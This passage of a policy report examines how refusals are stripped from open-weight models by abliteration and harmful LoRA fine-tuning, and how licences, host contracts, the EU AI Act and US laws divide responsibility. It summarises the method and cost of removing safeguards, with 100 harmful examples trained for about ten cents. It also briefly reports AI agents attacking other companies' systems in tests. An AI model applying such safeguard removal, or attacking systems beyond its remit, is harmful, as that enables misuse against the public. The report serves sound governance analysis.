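People have published thousands of open models with their refusals removed, often by a method called abliteration, which edits the weights directly. Counts of these models differ because researchers and journalists count different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how models derive from one another and from harmful datasets, and so found models that nobody had labeled as uncensored. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) counted only abliterated models on Hugging Face. The figures in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which The Irish Times reprinted from the Financial Times, come from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created one of the tools for removing refusals.

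| Date | Number of models | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over 11,000 | Uncensored models, labeled or not | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024 | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Models made with Weidmann's tool, with 13 million downloads | The Irish Times |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models on Hugging Face with tags indicating removed refusals | Stokel-Walker |

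These groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't measure how many people use the models, since one person can download many files and most published models may attract very little interest. The tenfold rise since 2024 is better evidence of a trend, because both figures cover the same kind of model on the same site.

Safeguards can be removed so quickly that a developer has almost no time to react. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Microsoft took hours to withdraw WizardLM-2, which would have been too slow in this case.

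Most of these models probably never passed through a fine-tuning service. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face, and anyone with the weights can make one on their own computer. Even if a fine-tuning service screened every upload perfectly, these counts would barely change.

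Pretraining filters have a better chance of helping, because removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge the model never had. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in the Financial Times report that a model without dangerous knowledge might be too naive to notice malicious use. This concern is reasonable for a model that still has its refusals, but a model without them wouldn't refuse even if it detected malicious use.

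### The case for permanence

Because released weights cannot be recalled, people who depend on an open model can keep using a downloaded copy for as long as they have suitable hardware. By contrast, OpenAI decided how long ChatGPT users could keep using GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after complaints from paying users, some of whom needed more time to move their work to another model. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026.

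A host's customers get only part of this protection. When AWS drops several Llama models from Bedrock in March 2027, an insurer that tuned one of them there might lose its tuned version. It could still tune the same base model again at another host, which it could not do with Claude 3 Haiku.

Researchers have an even stronger reason to value permanence, because they cannot repeat an experiment on a model they can no longer access. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in 2023. OpenAI scheduled the last GPT-3.5 Turbo models to shut down in October 2026, after which outsiders cannot repeat that half of the experiment. Anyone can still repeat the Llama half, and researchers were still testing new defenses on Llama 2 in 2026. Research on emergent misalignment will have the same problem, since some of its clearest results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Once OpenAI and Microsoft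 have both retired those models, nobody outside the two companies will be able to test a new explanation on the models that showed the effect.

Models that don't refuse requests also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told NPR that they can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Weidmann argues that giving only the powerful access to unrestricted models would lock existing power structures in place. He is working to keep his tool available if platforms start removing the models made with it.

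Permanence can also do harm. A downloaded model gets a fix only if its owner installs it, so an insurer that never updates its model keeps every weakness that researchers later find in it. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for reliability in a model that writes ordinary claims letters, but it would be much harder to accept in one that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

A closed-model vendor could offer much of the benefit of permanent access without publishing weights by promising a year's notice before shutdown, selling dedicated capacity afterward, and keeping retired snapshots available to approved researchers. An open-weight developer has no comparable substitute for recall, so it has to decide before release whether it can accept never being able to withdraw the model.

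## What licences, contracts and laws require of developers and hosts

A developer that cannot take back its released weights can still set conditions on their use through a licence. A host can set more conditions in its contract with each customer, and the law adds duties that neither company can waive.

### Licences and model cards

Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy that bans uses such as developing weapons, writing malware and committing fraud. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also banned deliberately removing the model's safety measures. This ban covers a customer who trains a Llama model on harmful examples to stop it refusing, but not an insurer that accidentally weakens refusals while tuning on claims letters. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, but it has to identify them first.

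Google's terms for Gemma 3 require anyone who distributes the model or a tuned version of it, or offers either as a hosted service, to include Google's use restrictions in their own agreement with users. This gives a host a contractual reason to close an abusive account, but the host does not have to look for abuse.

Other developers ask for much less. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence with a short usage policy that mainly requires users to obey the law. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 open-weight models under Apache 2.0. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds only that very large commercial users must display the model's name. None of these licences forbids removing a model's refusals.

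OpenAI instead gives advice in the gpt-oss model card, which describes the model and its risks. A host can ignore this advice without breaking any agreement with OpenAI. In the card, OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and that it could not then revoke access. It also says companies may need to add their own safeguards to match those protecting OpenAI's hosted models, and advises them to filter the model's written reasoning before showing it to users.

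### What hosts put in their contracts

The standard contracts of two hosts make customers responsible for their data and allow the host to intervene without requiring it to. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers are responsible for every dataset they upload, and the company accepts no responsibility to them for the creation of fine-tuned models. The company may monitor customers' activity, through automated or manual review, but is not obliged to. Under Together AI's terms, updated in May 2026, customers are responsible for both inputs and outputs, and the company "may monitor" use of the service.

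Thinking Machines can quickly suspend a customer if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, and Together AI can do so to prevent a credible risk of harm. Neither contract specifically bans removing a model's refusals, but Thinking Machines could rely on its broad ban on uses it considers harmful, and Together AI on its ban on material that encourages crime. Both companies also require customers to follow the licences of the models they tune, so a ban in Llama's policy applies to customers who tune Llama. Thinking Machines says it is not a party to those licences.

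The contracts differ more about who pays when something goes wrong. A Thinking Machines Lab customer agrees to cover, without limit, the company's losses from claims arising from the customer's fine-tuning. The company's own liability to the customer is usually capped at the greater of $100 and the past year's fees. Together AI's terms don't require customers to cover such losses. Together AI instead promises to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, up to $1 million, unless the customer broke a model's licence.

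These clauses only divide costs between the host and its customer. A pensioner defrauded with the help of a tuned model signed neither contract, and could still try to sue both companies. The customer's promise to cover losses also depends on its ability to pay, and someone who opened an account under a false name to build a fraud model is unlikely to pay anything.

Some terms that protect customers' privacy could make it harder for a host to respond to attacks. Thinking Machines promises not to use customers' data to develop or improve its technology, which might stop it from training a better upload filter on malicious files it has caught. Together AI lets customers opt out of data storage, which could leave it with no old uploads to rescan after researchers discover a new attack.

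Limits on sensitive data would also cause trouble for the insurer. Together AI's standard contract forbids customers to send it any financial or medical information, and Thinking Machines bans uploads of health, financial and other legally protected information. Real claims letters contain a lot of medical and financial detail, so the insurer would have to remove it before tuning or negotiate its own contract, an option Thinking Machines offers to large customers.

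### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. In fine-tuning research, "provider" means whoever runs the tuning service, so "model provider" here means a provider in the Act's sense.

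Every model provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The duties that directly concern misuse apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Their providers must also test the models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and cyberattack.

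A host does not usually become a model provider by offering someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. Provider status also depends on who first makes the model available in the EU, and a host that offers Llama after Meta has published it there is not the first. However, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there counts as the model's provider.

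Hosts therefore have few duties under this part of the Act, even though they run the tuning jobs. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes cloud and model platforms as intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates", although they could be central to monitoring risks and sharing information.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the EU AI Act leaves open who must comply after someone modifies a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which fill this gap, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model as an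 indication of such a change.

Modifiers that can't find out or estimate how much compute trained the original model use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A company that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

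The European Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even a host that retrained a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 for safety would be well below the threshold, because the retraining run estimated earlier needed about 4.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about 80 times less than a third of 10²³. A host therefore has little reason to fear that hardening a model would make it a model provider.

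A customer who fine-tunes a closed model never holds its weights. In a footnote, the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or someone else modified the model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. On this reasoning, OpenAI may be the modifier when a customer tunes GPT-4.1 on its service. The Commission treats the original provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so any systemic-risk duties OpenAI has for GPT-4.1 could extend to the tuned versions.

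For open weights, the footnote is less helpful because the Commission doesn't say whether the host or the customer is the modifier. The host controls the weights during the fine-tuning job, while the customer chooses the data and may download the result. So far this hardly matters, since neither comes close to the threshold.

#### What the open-source exemption covers

A developer that publishes a model's weights and qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to write the technical documentation, prepare separate documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers must assess and reduce misuse even if they publish the weights.

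Many "open" models may not qualify. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the European Commission lists limits based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, so Llama appears not to qualify. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence contain no such limit.

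The Commission lets a licence qualify even if it restricts uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A developer can also sell optional services, presumably including fine-tuning, provided the model remains free to download and fully usable without them.

### One LoRA run under the Act

Suppose a customer of a European host wants Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing, and trains a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful examples for five epochs. In the tests described earlier, that was enough to remove nearly all of the model's refusals. If each example is 500 tokens long, the job processes 250,000 tokens. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion. Using the same rule of roughly six operations per parameter per token, the computation is

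Original model: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

LoRA run: 6 × 8 billion × 250,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

The second figure is a little too high, because LoRA doesn't update the original weights. The Commission's threshold is a third of the original computation, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, so the run is 20 million times too small to meet it. At the GPU price and speed assumed earlier, the run would cost about ten cents. A customer would have to spend about $2 million on the same model to reach the threshold.

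Meta, the model provider, released Llama 3.1 in 2024. The EU AI Act gives providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply, so Meta needs the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary by then. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk, Meta has no duty under these rules to test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals.

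The host has no duty under the EU's rules for general-purpose models to screen the upload or test the result, because it didn't develop the model, wasn't the first to offer it in the EU, and didn't modify it enough to become a model provider. Its own contract may allow it to do both, and it can close the account.

The customer isn't a model provider either, and publishing the adapter wouldn't make it one. It breaches its contract if the host's terms forbid the data or the intended use, and it can commit a crime by using the model for fraud or malware. But the rules for general-purpose models don't require it to tell anyone that the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

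The European Commission could in theory take a stricter view, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and a model that has gone from refusing nearly everything harmful to refusing almost nothing has arguably undergone a significant change. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the threshold, so a customer could reasonably expect the Commission not to pursue a ten-cent fine-tuning job.

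artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that the threshold may be insufficient for modifications that use little computation but substantially change a model's behavior and risks. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes looking at changes in behavior instead. A behavioral test could catch the LoRA run, but it could also catch the insurer whose harmless data had weakened the model's refusals, and someone would have to pay for testing every tuned model.

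The developer's duties change if the base model has systemic risk. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and it is foreseeable that someone will remove the model's refusals using little compute. The developer would then have to take this into account before release, for instance through worst-case testing, although the Commission doesn't explicitly draw this conclusion. The host and the customer would still have no such duty.

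#### Duties for what the customer builds

A customer with no duties for the model can still have duties for the product it builds, depending on how it uses the product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says that a system can move into a higher risk category when its owner uses it for something new. Using the model for claims letters would probably not make the insurer's system high-risk, but using it to set health insurance prices probably would. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the rules for such high-risk uses apply from December 2, 2027. A fraudster's private model may never enter the high-risk category, because the fraudster's use isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

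### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a model provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي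 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, and that a request did not mean a company had broken the law.

The Commission has not named the recipients, so some may also be hosts. But the requests concern the duties of model providers, and a company that only tunes other developers' models would have little to report.

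In September, after AI agents from OpenAI had attacked other companies' systems during tests, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could work well against a closed model, but with an open-weight model it could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

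Hosts may have a way to report problems with a developer. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. These companies can already file a formal complaint against a model provider. A host that sells a finished chatbot would probably count as a downstream provider, but a host that sells only fine-tuning and access to the tuned model might not.

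### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total, but a company is covered only if it used that much computation itself. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

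The law therefore doesn't cover an ordinary host or fine-tuner, however dangerous the tuned model is. It may cover a large company that runs a fine-tuning service because the company has also trained its own frontier model, but the company's duties then concern that model rather than the ones it hosts for others. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the example, isn't a frontier model, because training it took about 1/140 of the threshold computation.

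New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it is aimed at companies that train frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 appears to have the same focus, so it would not cover an ordinary host or fine-tuner either.

### Voluntary guidance

Voluntary guidance covers hosts more fully. The US standards agency NIST published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in January 2025. Most of its advice is for developers, such as estimating how people could misuse a model before deciding how to release it, but this draft added suggestions for other companies in the supply chain.

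Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* in 2024. The report distinguishes the organizations that train models from those that adapt them, host them and build applications with them, and recommends ways for each to prevent, detect and respond to misuse. A company like Together AI doesn't fit neatly into one of these roles, because it hosts the model and runs the adaptation while its customer decides what the model will learn.

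### Duties of the developer, the host and the customer

The table lists the binding duties that apply when one company has trained a model and another tunes it for a customer. "Large developers" means those covered by the state laws, and "systemic risk" means the EU category.

| Duty | Developer | Host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model | Yes in the EU, unless the open-source exemption applies | No | Only for a modification above the one-third threshold |
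| Assess misuse before release | Yes for systemic risk, and for large developers | No | No |
| Follow limits on use | Sets them in the licence, if it wants any | Must pass them on for Gemma 3 | Yes, under the licence and the host's contract |
| Keep harmful examples out of the upload | No | May screen, but need not | Yes, under the host's contract |
| Test whether the tuned model still refuses | **No clear duty** | **No duty** | **No duty** |
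| Monitor how people use the tuned model | **No clear duty** | May monitor, but need not | **No general duty** |
| Report a serious incident | Yes for systemic risk, and under state laws | **No duty** | Only if its product falls under other rules |
| Warn hosts about a new fine-tuning attack | **No clear duty** | Not applicable | **No duty** |
| Stop access to a harmful tuned model | Only if the Commission orders measures, and not for downloaded copies | May suspend the account, but need not | Must stop if its licence ends |

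## Who should answer for a harmful fine-tune

The law doesn't require anyone to do some important jobs, such as testing whether a tuned model still refuses harmful requests. Whether a developer, a host or a customer should do them depends partly on what makes someone responsible for a harm, and there are three conflicting principles for deciding that. Answering for a harmful model can mean being punished, paying the victims, or having to take precautions beforehand, and each may fall on a different company.

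### The power to prevent it

1. A company that can prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost should do so.
2. The developer can filter the pretraining text and harden the model once for every host. The host can screen every upload and test every model tuned on its service.

Therefore, the developer should answer for missing filters and hardening, and the host for missing screening and tests.

One can roughly estimate whether audits come at a "reasonable cost". In the earlier example, a host that audited 10,000 jobs a month caught five or six attackers and flagged about 100 honest customers. If each audit costs $1 and investigating each false alarm costs $50, the host spends about $15,000, or roughly $2,700 per attacker caught. The audits are worthwhile if a malicious model does more damage than that on average and the attackers don't simply go elsewhere. Hardening is much harder to assess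 this way, because its benefit varies greatly between models and nearly vanishes against someone who holds the weights. The principle therefore supports a duty to filter more strongly than a duty to harden.

Giving up control of a model is a choice, and a company can be judged for it by what it could foresee at the time. Otherwise, a company could try to escape this kind of responsibility by giving up its power, and the principle would seem to reward the companies with the least control. A developer can't stop anyone from fine-tuning weights it has already published, and a host can't monitor a model that its customer has downloaded. A developer that publishes a model containing dangerous knowledge should still answer for the release, even if it can't control what happens afterward.

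### Knowledge of the use

1. People should answer for harm that they knew about, or would have discovered with reasonable care, and could have helped to stop.
2. The customer knows what the model is for. The host can see the upload and, if it serves the model, the requests.
3. The developer of an open-weight model usually sees neither.

Therefore, the host and the customer should answer for the harm.

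The third premise is well supported. WXXI News reports that the companies behind open-weight models have no idea how people use them. Closed-model vendors, by contrast, know from usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological attacks with their models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

A host held responsible for what it knows has a reason not to look. Abliteration, a startup that sells access to models without refusals, advertises in *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* that it retains no requests or answers. The first premise includes the words "with reasonable care" so that a host also answers for whatever an ordinary check would have found. Privacy justifies deleting customers' text but not leaving it unchecked, because a classifier can read each request before the host deletes it, as on Bedrock.

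### The last deliberate act

1. When an informed person freely chooses to do harm, that person is responsible, and the people who supplied ordinary tools are not.
2. The customer chooses the examples and decides what to do with the model.

Therefore, the customer should answer for the harm.

Most people would blame a forger rather than the company that sold the printer, and nobody could sell general-purpose tools if sellers had to answer for what every buyer did with them. But holding only the customer responsible for a harmful fine-tune gives hosts and developers no reason to take precautions, and the victims get nothing if the customer opened the account under a false name.

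Its defenders can reply that blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among people. A customer can be fully to blame for a fraud while the host is also to blame for not running a filter. This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the second half of the first premise. The remaining principle is good for deciding whom to punish, but it doesn't settle who should have to take precautions.

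### Three cases

Suppose a customer fine-tunes an open model on 100 explicitly harmful examples, using a host that screens nothing, and then uses the model to defraud pensioners. The customer is to blame under every one of the principles, and the host is also to blame under the first two. The upload filter that Huang and colleagues tested would have flagged about 92 of the 100 examples, and the host was unaware of them only because it didn't check.

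The host's best defense is that the customer could have downloaded the model and tuned it at home. If so, screening would have prevented less harm, but this applies only to customers with the necessary skill and hardware. The developer has much less to answer for, because fraud requires no rare knowledge that a pretraining filter could have removed, and no hardening method has reliably withstood fine-tuning on purely harmful data in independent tests.

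Suppose the host screens every upload and audits every model, but a disguised dataset gets through. The developer's own tests had shown that this kind of data quickly removes the model's refusals, and the developer told nobody. The developer seems to bear some responsibility, since the host could have looked for such data if it had been told. Under the knowledge principle, though, the developer would not be responsible because it never saw the job. The principle should therefore cover knowledge of a model's weaknesses as well as knowledge of its use. The power principle also makes the developer responsible, because it could have warned the host with little effort.

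The warning would have to be specific, because a competent host would learn nothing new from a general one like that in the gpt-oss model card. It would need to include, in confidence, what kind of data defeats the refusals and how many training steps that takes. If a host ignored such a warning, most of the responsibility would pass to that host.

In the third case, the insurer tunes a model on its claims letters and lets policyholders chat with it. A policyholder's teenage son asks about extreme dieting, and the model gives dangerous advice that it would have refused to give before tuning. Nobody chose to do harm, so no one is responsible under the last-act principle. Nobody knew that tuning had weakened the model's refusals. Screening the upload would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with the letters.

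The risk was foreseeable, though. Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that customers could damage a model's safety without intending to. The host could have compared the model's refusals before and after tuning for a few dollars at most. The insurer could have done so too, but it probably didn't know it needed to. The host should therefore bear most of the responsibility, unless it told the insurer about the problem. A law that required hosts only to screen uploads would miss this case, so hosts would also have to test the tuned models.

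### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The public argument in July 2026 was mostly about developers. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI also signed. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported 77 signatories.

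The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise argues that the July attack on Hugging Face counts against relying on closed models, because the models involved were OpenAI's, running in an internal test.

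The letter also compares open weights to open-source software, which many people inspect and improve together. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them, because downloaded models, unlike many programs, don't install security updates automatically.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27. He opposes banning open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. He thinks testing should establish whether open models are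 more dangerous, and that it would have to include China to be effective.

Amodei's proposal fits the power principle well, because it would make developers act while they still can. Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to benefit from scrutiny of open models. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

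The same test would be harder on open-weight developers. A closed-model vendor whose model failed could add filters and monitoring, while an open-weight developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. But this reflects a real difference in what the two can do after release. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have an independent body set the pass mark, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

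Neither side's proposals would do much about the insurer's model or the pensioners. Both sets of proposals concern the release of models, and a small model that can write a fraudulent letter might never be capable enough for testing to be required.

### Proposals for hosts

Hosts could be required to run classifiers that screen for the most dangerous uses, and to check who their customers are. Identity checks matter most where classifiers are weak. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters and output screening are badly suited to biological AI tools, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes three tiers of customer checks, inspired by the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow.

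Such checks also burden honest customers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, supported a US proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers but warned against imposing costly burdens on the companies. A host could ask the insurer for little more than proof that it is a registered business, but ask much more of a customer who wants to tune a model on virology.

Abliteration, by contrast, launched a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with many of its safeguards removed at the end of August 2026. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder says the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Customers can add their own guardrails, but the company has not yet introduced robust identity verification.

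The company can appeal to the last-act principle, since its customers decide what to allow. But it applies that principle inconsistently, because it accepts that customers shouldn't decide everything. A spokesperson said its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The company's argument about defenders is a good reason to give security firms access, but a much weaker reason to give the same access to people whose identity nobody has checked. Verifying identity would delay a security firm only once, when it opened its account.

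### Why duties on one side are not enough

If duties fell only on hosts, dangerous knowledge would remain in the base models, and attackers could move to a careless host. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argues similarly that, in biosecurity, voluntary standards penalize companies that invest in safety while others avoid the cost. A law could make every host in a country follow the same rules, but it would not cover foreign hosts or an attacker's own computer. Duties on hosts would therefore work better for very large models, which few attackers can run on their own computers.

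If only developers had duties, they would have to prevent misuse they can't see. Tech Policy Press describes a common argument that safety controls on open models are pointless because attackers will use a version with the safeguards removed. A developer can respond by removing the refusals before testing the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The federal government has not asked for this, and its voluntary pre-release check exempts all open-source models, as Wright reports.

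Testing a model with its safeguards stripped works for biological weapons, which require rare knowledge that a developer can look for and perhaps remove. It doesn't work for fraud, because writing a fraudulent letter takes the same ability as writing an honest one, and only someone who can see how the customer uses the model can tell which it is writing. A developer also can't predict how each customer's harmless data will affect the model's refusals. The developer's choices therefore matter most for harms that depend on rare knowledge, while the host's matter most for fraud and for refusals that weaken unnoticed.

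### What a shared arrangement would need

Shared responsibility would follow earlier advice. In 2024, Stanford HAI urged policymakers to focus on downstream use and information sharing instead of the distinction between open and closed models. NTIA, a US government agency, recommended evaluating models across their whole range of uses, from the developer through hosting platforms to particular businesses.

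The developer would have to give hosts either its alignment data or a hardened checkpoint. With the data, a host could add refusals that match the developer's policy. Publishing the data might help attackers, so the developer could share it with hosts in confidence. A hardened checkpoint would need to come with test results. If refusals had held for 500 updates at a certain learning rate, with up to 2% harmful examples, a host could keep jobs within those limits. Without such results, the host would have to guess the limits or run the tests itself.

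Hosts would have to report incidents in return. A useful report would give the model version, the kind of data, the training settings and how the host discovered the problem, without naming the customer. One strange upload may mean nothing to a single host, but the same pattern at five hosts would probably indicate an attack. Some hosts may not want to report their failures to a developer such as Mistral, which competes with them for fine-tuning customers. A neutral organization could collect the reports and remove the hosts' names.

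The developer would also have to deliver its repairs to hosts, not only post them on the model's page. It would need a list of hosts, a notice listing the affected versions, and a way for hosts to confirm the new file is genuine. Each host would then need a deadline for offering the repaired version, closing the old one to new jobs, and retesting the models already tuned from it. The insurer would need time to recheck its letters, so a host might allow a few months for an ordinary weakness but only days for one that could help someone build a weapon.

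Some developers will refuse to take part, and others will have gone out of business. A host that offers one of their models could do the developer's share of the work or stop offering the model for tuning. This would give developers a commercial reason to support their models, but it could be too expensive for small hosts if it applied to every model.

The requirements could therefore depend on how dangerous the model is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and proposes tiers of openness based on assessed risk. The same tiers could determine how much support a developer owes its hosts. Better safeguards would reduce everyone's work. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, which sets out US policy options for the biological risks of open weights, describes the ideal outcome as safeguards so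 robust that nobody has to implement those options.
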